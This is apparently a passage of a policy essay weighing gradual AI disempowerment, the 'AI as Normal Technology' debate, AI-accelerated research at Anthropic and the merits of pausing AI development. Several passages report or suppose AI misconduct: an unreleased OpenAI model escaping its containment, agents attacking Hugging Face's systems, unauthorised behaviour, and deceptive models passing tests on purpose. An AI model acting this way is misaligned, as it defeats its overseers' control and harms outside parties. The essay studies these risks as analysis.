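Timing also matters, because a strike that would succeed in one decade could fail in the next. Suppose a government gives in whenever strikers can cost it 20 per cent of its revenue. While taxes on wages supply 80 per cent of that revenue, a quarter of the workforce can force it to give in by striking. If AI cuts the share to 40 per cent, half the workforce has to strike. If the share falls below 20 per cent, even a strike by the whole workforce would fail. The example is simplified, since real governments also respond to votes and public opinion.

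Kulveit and colleagues are most convincing about the later stage, when automated police might predict and suppress a protest before it grew. Jedlička is most convincing about the earlier stage, because people who expect to lose power may act while they still have it. Nobody knows whether the public will become alarmed before it loses its bargaining power, and a milder, comfortable decline would give people few reasons for alarm.

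As with the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed, a conditional scenario does not have to account for politics, but a forecast does. Kasirzadeh's scenario is mostly conditional, since she uses it to show that a slow route to catastrophe exists. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, forecasts a 50 per cent chance, on top of other risks, that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

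Kulveit and colleagues fall between the two. They give no probability, but calling the risk "substantial" is a weak forecast. Suppose replacement would end in disempowerment 80 per cent of the time if nobody resisted it, and effective resistance would remove the danger. If there is a 90 per cent chance that resistance fails, the risk is 72 per cent. If Jedlička is right and that chance is only 25 per cent, the risk is 20 per cent. His critique would then have greatly reduced the estimate, but a 20 per cent chance of permanently losing control would still be alarming.

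Relaxing because resistance is expected would also be a mistake. People resist when they think something is wrong, and reading papers like these is one way they might come to think so. If everyone assumed that others would resist, there would be less resistance than Jedlička expects.

### Public resistance in 2026

There is good evidence that the British public is not passive about AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) describes a June survey of 2,055 adults, in which 42 per cent said they deliberately limited their use of AI. The share who thought AI had more risks than benefits rose from 48 per cent in October 2023 to 52 per cent. Adults in Generation Z were more likely than millennials or baby boomers both to limit their use and to use AI regularly, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for why they limit it.

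The reasons people gave offer Jedlička less support. The most common was concern about privacy, security and compliance, at 29 per cent, followed by a preference for working as they already did, at 22 per cent. Someone who avoids a chatbot for fear of leaking data may start using it once the company fixes the problem. People who limit their use of AI may also still use it a lot, and YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons use AI every week.

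In the same King's survey, 70 per cent said that avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible even if they wanted to. Kate Devlin, who co-wrote the survey report, rejects determinism. In *Down with AI doom* (2026), she argues that talk of inevitability hides decisions that people make, and points to copyright lawsuits, marches against data centres, and tens of thousands of letters to members of Parliament about private data. But she also describes a widespread feeling of powerlessness. A person can stop using a chatbot, but can't easily stop an employer or a bank from using AI on them. Kulveit and colleagues similarly predict that opting out will become harder as more of social life passes through AI.

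According to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), one in five of the British public think AI will create civil unrest. Euronews (2026) reports that anti-AI movements such as "QuitGPT" are starting to form. This fits the idea that anticipation has effects of its own, but people who predict unrest do not necessarily take part in it.

Some American school districts have gone beyond individual refusal and restricted students' use of AI. In September 2026 New York City announced a ban on AI for students up to the eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. Klein (2026) reports in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that the ban affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the city's enrolment. Los Angeles announced restrictions the same week.

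Both districts had restricted AI before. Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it the following month. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. The first round of restrictions was over within a year, but the new ones may last longer because they cover more than one chatbot and come after several years of experience.

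Schools can also resist AI fairly easily. A state school that bans it doesn't quickly lose pupils to a cheaper rival, whereas a law firm or factory that did the same might lose customers. The bans therefore show that public institutions can refuse AI where competition is weak, which Kulveit and colleagues could accept without changing their argument. The evidence against them would be much stronger if an industry in which AI was clearly cheaper kept people in charge for ten years because of a law or union contract that its companies had tried and failed to overturn.

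## The argument that AI is a normal technology

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies and governments into handing decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already argued that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, think AI will spread slowly enough for people to stay in charge of it. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform society as those did, over decades and through the people and organisations that adopt it.

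Narayanan and Kapoor write that their view "rejects technological determinism", especially the idea that AI is an agent that determines its own future. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that a technology's social effects emerge from how people interact with it, so nobody can predict those effects from the technology alone. They judge that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast about AI through 2026 was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. That result fits their view, though it comes from only one forecast.

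Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the effects claim and hold that people have a great deal of choice about what AI does. They are much closer to accepting the autonomy claim, because they think people have little choice about whether capable AI will exist. They think AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they argue that governments can't keep powerful AI in a few hands because the knowledge is already widespread and the costs keep falling.

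### Description, prediction and prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor use "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it. Evidence for one is not always evidence for the others. AI could be an ordinary tool today and something else in ten years, and the prescription could be right even if the description is wrong. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, but for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is not normal, defenders can't safely slow down while attackers speed up.

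Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction", because they think people's choices could lead to radically different futures. This makes the prediction hard to separate from the prescription. If a company gave an AI system control of a power grid and the result was a disaster, Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the company had ignored their advice, but that reply would also keep an obvious failure from counting against the prediction.

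"AI as Normal Technology" makes some predictions that evidence could more clearly refute. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections. It also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform people at persuading others to act against their own interests. A large and lasting lead for AI systems over expert forecasters would refute the first prediction, but a tie would not.

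### From invention to adoption

The essay distinguishes several stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws or a different kind of organisation. In a talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan illustrates the stages with a language model, a code editor built on it, and individuals who use the editor to make simple apps.

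Safety is one reason to expect a delay between the invention of an AI method and its use. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. More complex models are harder to check, as the health software company Epic found with a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting the doctor's diagnosis.

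Organisations also need time to change. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and they also had to change how they hired, trained and managed workers.

A third delay comes from learning in the real world. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because a car that learns from its mistakes on a public road can kill someone. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so an AI system can't learn it by reading.

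For these reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor distrust measures of how many people have tried AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. These figures are too old to show how intensively people use AI now, but they show that people can have access to it and still use it little.

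### Whether adoption follows laws of its own

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they assume AI is similar enough to past technologies to spread in similar ways, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. A critic could reply that this is determinism about adoption instead of invention. If electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread regardless of what anyone wanted, people seem to have as little control over the pace of adoption as the founders of Mechanize think they have over the order of inventions.

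Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is at most softly determinist about how fast people adopt AI, and it leaves them free to decide what they use it for. Habits and organisations usually change slowly without anyone deciding that they should, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't treat the pace as fixed. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries differ greatly in how well they spread inventions through their economies. They also give examples of laws that sped up adoption. In 2000 the United States made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped online commerce, and in 2016 clear federal rules for small drones led to a rapid rise in their use.

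However, the more people can change the pace of adoption, the less reliably we can predict the future pace from the past. A forecast of slow adoption depends on most governments and companies behaving roughly as they did with electricity. *AI is not normal technology* also objects that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with earlier technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. An AI system might help factory owners work out where to put their machines, which electricity could not do. This would shorten one part of the delay, although the owners would still have to retrain their staff and pay for new buildings.

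### Control of a tool

Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". The "should" is advice that is useful only if the "can" is true. They argue for the "can" rather than assuming it.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to change its environment. Researchers who worry about superintelligence usually expect very capable systems to gain power, so they try to give those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the systems from gaining power. They suggest giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring it as it runs, making its actions reversible, and adding circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a limit. They expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of supervision.

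In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that AI will never become far more capable than people who have AI to help them, which would make AI much easier to control. Their argument also relies on companies wanting to keep control. They note that Waymo, which had a strong safety record with self-driving cars, did better commercially than Cruise and Uber, which did not. They admit, though, that social media companies prospered while neglecting safety, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

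More importantly, "AI as Normal Technology" also concedes that if a person must approve every decision, the person tends to become a rubber stamp or the company loses to a less careful competitor. The paper predicts that companies will be constantly tempted to let AI carry out larger tasks without supervision, but that the resulting errors will discourage them from giving up too much control. That would work if the errors were costly to the system's owner, but not if the system were reliable and profitable, which is the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues, because the company would then have no commercial reason to keep people in charge.

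Narayanan and Kapoor don't think technology is neutral, even though the word "tool" suggests instrumentalism. They warn, for example, that training an AI to pursue a single objective over a long period is especially likely to produce behaviour its developers did not intend. In Feenberg's table they belong with the critical theorists.

"AI as Normal Technology" is least convincing about deception. It argues that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, so one that took its instructions too literally would fail early. But a deceptive system could pass those early tests on purpose. The paper calls deception an engineering problem and predicts that AI will help detect it. That may be right, but deception is harder to detect in models that can recognise a test.

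### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build models, and bans on open-weight models. They doubt that governments could enforce such limits, and they think the limits would create new dangers. If most products relied on a few models, one flaw could affect all of them, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Restriction would also concentrate power in a few companies.

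Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. Many of their proposals would be useful whether or not superintelligence is possible, such as protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents, and helping software developers use AI to find flaws. They also propose open models and competing regulators, which would help if AI is a normal technology but, they acknowledge, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. This advice is reasonable for regulators, whose powers a legislature can alter, but less reassuring for open models, which nobody can recall once released.

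### The AI Futures Project's reply

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, is the best-known account of the opposite view. In its scenario, AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Scott Alexander and others from the group answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They disagree with the pair mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. They expect it to begin within two to ten years and to make most estimates of AI's limits irrelevant.

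They also think the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. A hospital had to approve the sepsis tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. Alexander, who is a doctor, cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor later replied that such surveys can group together very different uses. In figures from the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI in some way, but only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The surveys asked different questions, so neither establishes how deeply AI had entered medicine. Still, Alexander and his colleagues are right that an institution can change before its managers decide it should.

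Their more important argument is that a few users, namely AI companies, governments and armed forces, matter far more than the rest. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so the delays that hold back a hospital barely affect them. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis. This is a serious gap, since military pressure ended Japan's long delay in 1853.

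The AI Futures Project also doubts that learning from experience must take AI decades. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so the slow progress of self-driving cars may only show that those systems needed too many examples. Alexander and his colleagues think control works well while AI is roughly as capable as people. They compare relying on control against a superintelligence to relying on ordinary computer security against Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. An intelligence agency facing such an opponent also has to make sure its own staff are loyal.

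Narayanan and Kapoor felt that this reply mostly failed to address their argument. They think self-improvement matters less, because an AI that improves itself still can't redesign the courts, hospitals and markets around it. Alexander and his colleagues answer that a superintelligence could overcome these obstacles too, for example by influencing officials to cut bureaucracy. This is a very strong effects claim, since it makes the result depend almost entirely on how capable the AI is. It would also be hard to test before such a system existed.

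### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all.

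Much of the dispute is therefore about when strong AGI will arrive. At the time, three *AI 2027* authors gave median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would take much longer, because they believe a system can become that adaptable only through long experience of the real world, not in a laboratory. They accept that their framework would fail or stop being useful if they are wrong about this.

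The two camps agreed on more policy than their public argument suggests. Both said that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not have autonomous control of critical infrastructure or government decisions. Both wanted independent audits and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that a rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous if it happened in secret, so companies should quickly publish what they learn about their systems' capabilities. They still disagreed about what would happen if alignment failed. *AI 2027* predicts that other controls will stop working as AI becomes superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect those controls to keep helping.

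### The 2026 revision

A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation called STABL and restated the position. They place views of AI on a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects.

| | Takes the obstacles less seriously | Takes the obstacles seriously |
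|---|---|---|
| **Takes AI's potential seriously** | Technological determinism: superintelligence will sweep the obstacles away | STABL: institutions set the pace, and people should reform them |
| **Takes AI's potential less seriously** | (No view described) | Preserving the status quo: technology must fit existing institutions |

"AI as Normal Technology" uses "determinism" to mean only the effects claim. It counts many AI executives as determinists, and also some of the industry's strongest critics, because they concentrate on slowing AI's capabilities. But these critics, like MIRI, reject the autonomy claim, and some may want to slow AI because institutions adapt slowly, which is a reason to take the obstacles seriously.

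The other half of the chart is a partial reply to the charge that determinism has moved to adoption. Kapoor and colleagues see the obstacles to adoption as partly matters of choice, and they criticise people who treat institutions as fixed. In drug development, for example, clinical trials will still take years even if AI finds promising drugs quickly. Many people end the discussion there, but Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether regulators could make trials faster, perhaps by replacing some of them with computer simulation.

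It is also in tension with the 2025 essay, which counted slow adoption in medicine and similar fields as protection against dangerous mistakes. The same trials that delay good drugs also stop bad ones. If reformers speed up the trials, the benefits will arrive sooner, but the forecast of slow change will be less secure and some of the protection may be lost.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought researchers were nowhere close to AI self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues now say they take it seriously and intend to measure it. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's very fast progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its progress on open-ended tasks. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the trials with newer models, since an early failure is weak evidence of how long the gap will last.

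### Faster research at Anthropic

Five days before that announcement, the evaluation organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the best evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

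The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index of benchmarks, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but less sure of its guess that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

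If progress stays at twice the old pace, what would have taken five years takes two and a half. If the pace also doubles every year from now on, the same progress takes about a year and a half. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks events are several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which makes compounding more plausible but doesn't establish it.

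The finding challenges the normal-technology argument where the AI Futures Project said it was weakest. An AI company can invent a method, build a tool with it and use the tool itself. Suppose a new method takes two years to research and its inventors need two months to adopt it. Doubling the speed of research cuts the total from 26 months to 14. In a hospital, where testing, approval and retraining might take another eight years, the total falls only from ten years to nine. The causes of delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe still apply to the hospital, but they give little reason to expect delay inside the company.

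Faster research also weakens the advice in "AI as Normal Technology" to worry less about the speed of development. If research moves twice as fast but laws and organisations take as long to change as before, twice as many new capabilities will arrive while they adapt. A safety rule written for one generation of models could be out of date before it takes effect. Resilience might still be the right response, but it would have to work with less warning.

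METR did not measure whether AI's effects on the rest of society are speeding up, or whether people can control more capable systems. Its evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, where Kapoor and colleagues already accept that progress is fast. So METR's estimate doesn't refute their claim that benchmarks are a poor guide to professional work, or their forecast for heavily regulated industries. It also doesn't weaken their concern about inequality and concentrated power, since those harms don't require superintelligence.

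It does reveal a difficulty for a policy both camps support. Institutions can adapt only to changes they know about, and competition gives companies a reason to keep the most useful evidence private. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could have helped other developers move faster. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

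Narayanan and Kapoor say that a technical breakthrough should not cast doubt on their thesis, because it concerns AI's effects and not its capabilities, though they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Better evidence would come from the industries where they expect delay. If hospitals or factories reorganised around AI within two or three years without lowering their safety standards, the comparison with electricity would have failed. If AI research kept accelerating for several years while those industries changed at their usual pace, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about the obstacles, at least for the capabilities AI had reached by then.

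## Pauses and delays: how much policy can change

Narayanan and Kapoor want to prepare society for AI's effects, whereas MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. A simple calculation makes such different policies easier to compare. The probability of an AI catastrophe equals the probability that somebody builds a dangerously powerful AI, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if somebody does:

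P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe if built)

With illustrative values of 0.9 and 0.2, the risk is 0.18. The table shows how several policies would change that risk if misuse accounts for 0.05 of the 0.2. A policy's governance leverage is how much it lowers the risk compared with no policy.

| Illustrative policy | P(built) | P(catastrophe if built) | Risk | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
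| **None** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0 |
| **A treaty against building it** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| **Safety work that halves the danger** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| **Measures aimed only at users, at their best** | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.135 | 0.045 |
| **The treaty and the safety work** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Together, the treaty and the safety work reduce risk by slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, because each leaves less risk for the other to remove.

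Someone who accepts the autonomy claim holds P(built) at 0.9 whatever governments do, so the treaty doesn't reduce the risk, but safety work is as useful as before. Someone who accepts a strong effects claim thinks safety work can't change the probability of catastrophe once the AI is built. If that probability is fixed at 0.2, only the treaty helps. Yudkowsky's view is close to this, but he puts the probability much higher. At 0.98, the same treaty would cut the overall risk from about 0.88 to 0.59 by lowering P(built) from 0.9 to 0.6.

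The neutrality claim affects how much of the 0.2 risk is attributed to misuse. If all the harm came from users, misuse would account for the full 0.2, and measures aimed at users could in principle remove all of it. If misuse accounts for only 0.05, those measures can remove at most 0.045, however well they are enforced.

Few people say which number they are holding fixed, but Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, comes close in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, so he treats the second number, the probability of disaster, as open to change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

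Amodei calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". A working treaty would disprove the first claim but not the second, which rests partly on the benefits he expects from AI. He also fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, but that objection applies only to a pause that some countries observe and others don't.

A one-third cut in the probability that powerful AI is built lowers the risk of catastrophe as much as a one-third cut in the probability that it causes catastrophe if built. The choice between policies also depends on the benefits, because a world that never builds powerful AI goes without any medicines that safer AI would have discovered.

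### What a delay is worth

A delay can leave P(built) at 1 and still lower the risk from powerful AI once it is built, provided people use the time to make it safer. So the common objection that somebody will build powerful AI eventually isn't enough to dismiss a pause. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for such a delay from the AI Futures Project. The group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, but it wants to delay it until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

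Suppose arrival is certain, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent today, and each year of preparation removes a tenth of the remaining risk. A one-year delay reduces the risk to 18 per cent and a ten-year delay to about 7 per cent.

Delay could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. As an invented example, suppose AI would save 30 million lives a year but has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills all of the roughly eight billion people alive. If each year of preparation removed a tenth of the remaining risk, the first year of waiting would save an expected 160 million lives and lose the 30 million that AI would have saved. Waiting would remain worthwhile for about 16 years.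 But if a year of preparation removed only a hundredth of the risk, the first year would save an expected 16 million lives, fewer than the 30 million lost.

The dispute over delay is therefore largely about how much an extra year would improve safety. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small will take many years. Neither has a measured rate of progress in safety on which to base an estimate.

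Even someone who thinks preparation is useless has a reason to want a delay, because it would give people more years before the catastrophe.

### Choosing the moment

The effect of a year's delay also depends on when it happens. Under the Collingridge dilemma, people who act early know too little about a technology, while those who act late face entrenched interests. Lead in petrol is an example. In the 1920s oil companies began adding lead to stop engines from knocking, and carmakers then designed engines around the improved fuel. The United States finished removing lead from fuel for ordinary cars only in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. The case doesn't fit the dilemma perfectly, because doctors warned about lead from the start, and even the poor knowledge of the time justified more caution than companies and governments showed.

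Amodei uses the first half of the dilemma to explain why he opposed a pause in 2023 and favours slowing down now. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models an "almost endless gold mine" for safety researchers.

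This argument is good as applied to technical research, but weaker for the other purposes of a pause. Governments could have used 2023 to write laws, train inspectors and negotiate with one another, none of which requires a model that can deceive people. Amodei also leaves out the second half of the dilemma. A pause now faces more opposition than it would have in 2023, because companies have since built data centres, customers have reorganised their work around AI, and governments have come to treat it as a strategic asset.

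Because Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem, he advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct after discovering a mistake. A pause does fairly well on this test, since a government can end one at any time. But the government may not be able to regain a lead it has lost to a country that did not pause.

Bostrom's policy of differential technological development, which slows dangerous technologies and speeds up protective ones, is more about the order in which technologies arrive than their dates. If AI that can disable power grids arrives in 2030, the defence against it arrives in 2034, and each unprotected year carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster, the total risk is about 19 per cent. Delaying both by three years leaves that risk unchanged, because the grids are still unprotected for four years. Delaying the AI by two years and bringing the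 defence forward by one cuts the unprotected period to one year and the risk to 5 per cent.

A pause that stopped all AI research equally would therefore do little good by this route. A pause would do more if safety researchers kept working during it. In practice, safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, as Dafoe's example of training on human feedback showed. And if Amodei is right about bacteria, safety researchers need capable models to study.

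### Technologies people have held back

The best-known case that slowing AI is possible is *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) by Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts. Grace noticed that people worried about AI often treated any pressure to build it as irresistible and any temporary delay as worthless. She responded by listing valuable technologies that people had slowed or given up, including human cloning, genetic modification of people, nuclear power and geoengineering. Some of this restraint was harmful. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although by Grace's figures the disease killed half a million people a year worldwide.

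A list of successes doesn't show how often restraint works, since anyone could list failures too. It is more useful to compare cases by whether people had a substitute for the technology, how much of an advantage they gave up, and whether they could verify that others were also holding back.

| Technology | Substitute | Advantage given up | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human cloning** | Other fertility treatment | Small, and decades away | Difficult |
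| **Blinding lasers** | Other weapons | Small | No inspections |
| **Civil supersonic flight** | Ordinary jets | A few hours a journey | Easy, because of the noise |
| **Nuclear power** | Coal, gas, later renewables | Moderate | Easy |
| **Nuclear weapons** | An ally's protection, for some states | Possibly decisive | Partial, through inspections |
| **Strong encryption** | None for secure online trade | Large and immediate | Nearly impossible |

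Restraint doesn't always need verification. Scientists announced the first cloned sheep in 1997 and the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018, yet nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, even though the United States has never passed a federal ban on human cloning. In 1995 governments agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently, at a time when a Chinese manufacturer was already offering one for sale. The agreement has no inspectors but has held fairly well, probably because blinding lasers offer little advantage to armies that already have guns.

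Supersonic flight helps separate the effect of a technology's competitive advantage from the effect of the technology itself, because airlines and air forces used similar engineering. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise, which helped confine Concorde mostly to ocean routes. Air forces kept their supersonic fighters because slower planes can lose battles, a more serious disadvantage than longer passenger flights. The civil ban may not last, since President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it in June 2025.

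Countries could make different choices about nuclear power without forcing them on their neighbours. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, but voters narrowly rejected it in a 1978 referendum, and the reactor never started. France went on to get most of its electricity from nuclear reactors. Austria could keep its policy whatever France did, because it could buy electricity from abroad.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for those who think, as the founders of Mechanize do, that a decisive advantage makes restraint impossible. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all began work towards a bomb and stopped, and South Africa built six and dismantled them. American protection gave some of these countries a partial substitute for a bomb, and inspectors could look for the large,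 unusual plants that make fissile material. Restraint greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not eliminate them. The great powers kept theirs, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Encryption had none of these advantages. Phil Zimmermann released a free program for encrypting email in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad despite American export controls. His supporters later printed its source code as a book, which the controls did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer.

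Powerful AI resembles the bomb during training and encryption afterwards. Training a leading model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. Once the model exists, someone who steals its weights can copy them as easily as people could copy Zimmermann's program. A limit on training is therefore much more likely to work than a limit on a model already in circulation, and any limit depends on companies protecting the weights.

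AI looks difficult on the other two questions. The advantage could be very large, and less capable AI is a good substitute only for some purposes. It might be enough for a hospital that wants help reading scans, but not for an army whose rival has something better. Research also keeps reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, so counting chips will become less reliable for verification.

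### Three delays in 2026

In 2026 the two leading American AI companies announced three delays in under four months, which suggests that competition leaves AI companies some choice about whether to wait.

OpenAI announced the first on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might cross its highest threshold for dangerous hacking ability.

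The second delay affected a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 17 November, 50 days after the confirmation, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

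Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept one model from the public, which could matter a great deal if that model was unusually likely to exceed its instructions. It did much less to delay capable AI, since customers had a newer model within two months. In the calculation, OpenAI may have lowered the second number but barely changed the first.

Anthropic announced the third delay on 30 November. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

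Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is so small because Anthropic stopped one training run but not its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods, and the run can use those improvements when it starts in January.

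In the earlier example, where each year of preparation removes a tenth of a 20 per cent risk, three extra days would reduce the risk to 19.98 per cent, and six weeks would reduce it to 19.8 per cent. But the example assumes that safety improves at a steady rate, and Anthropic also changed the rate. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to projects that include alignment. This is differential technological development inside one company. It could easily matter more than when training starts, and Lifland's estimate for the pretraining delay doesn't include it.

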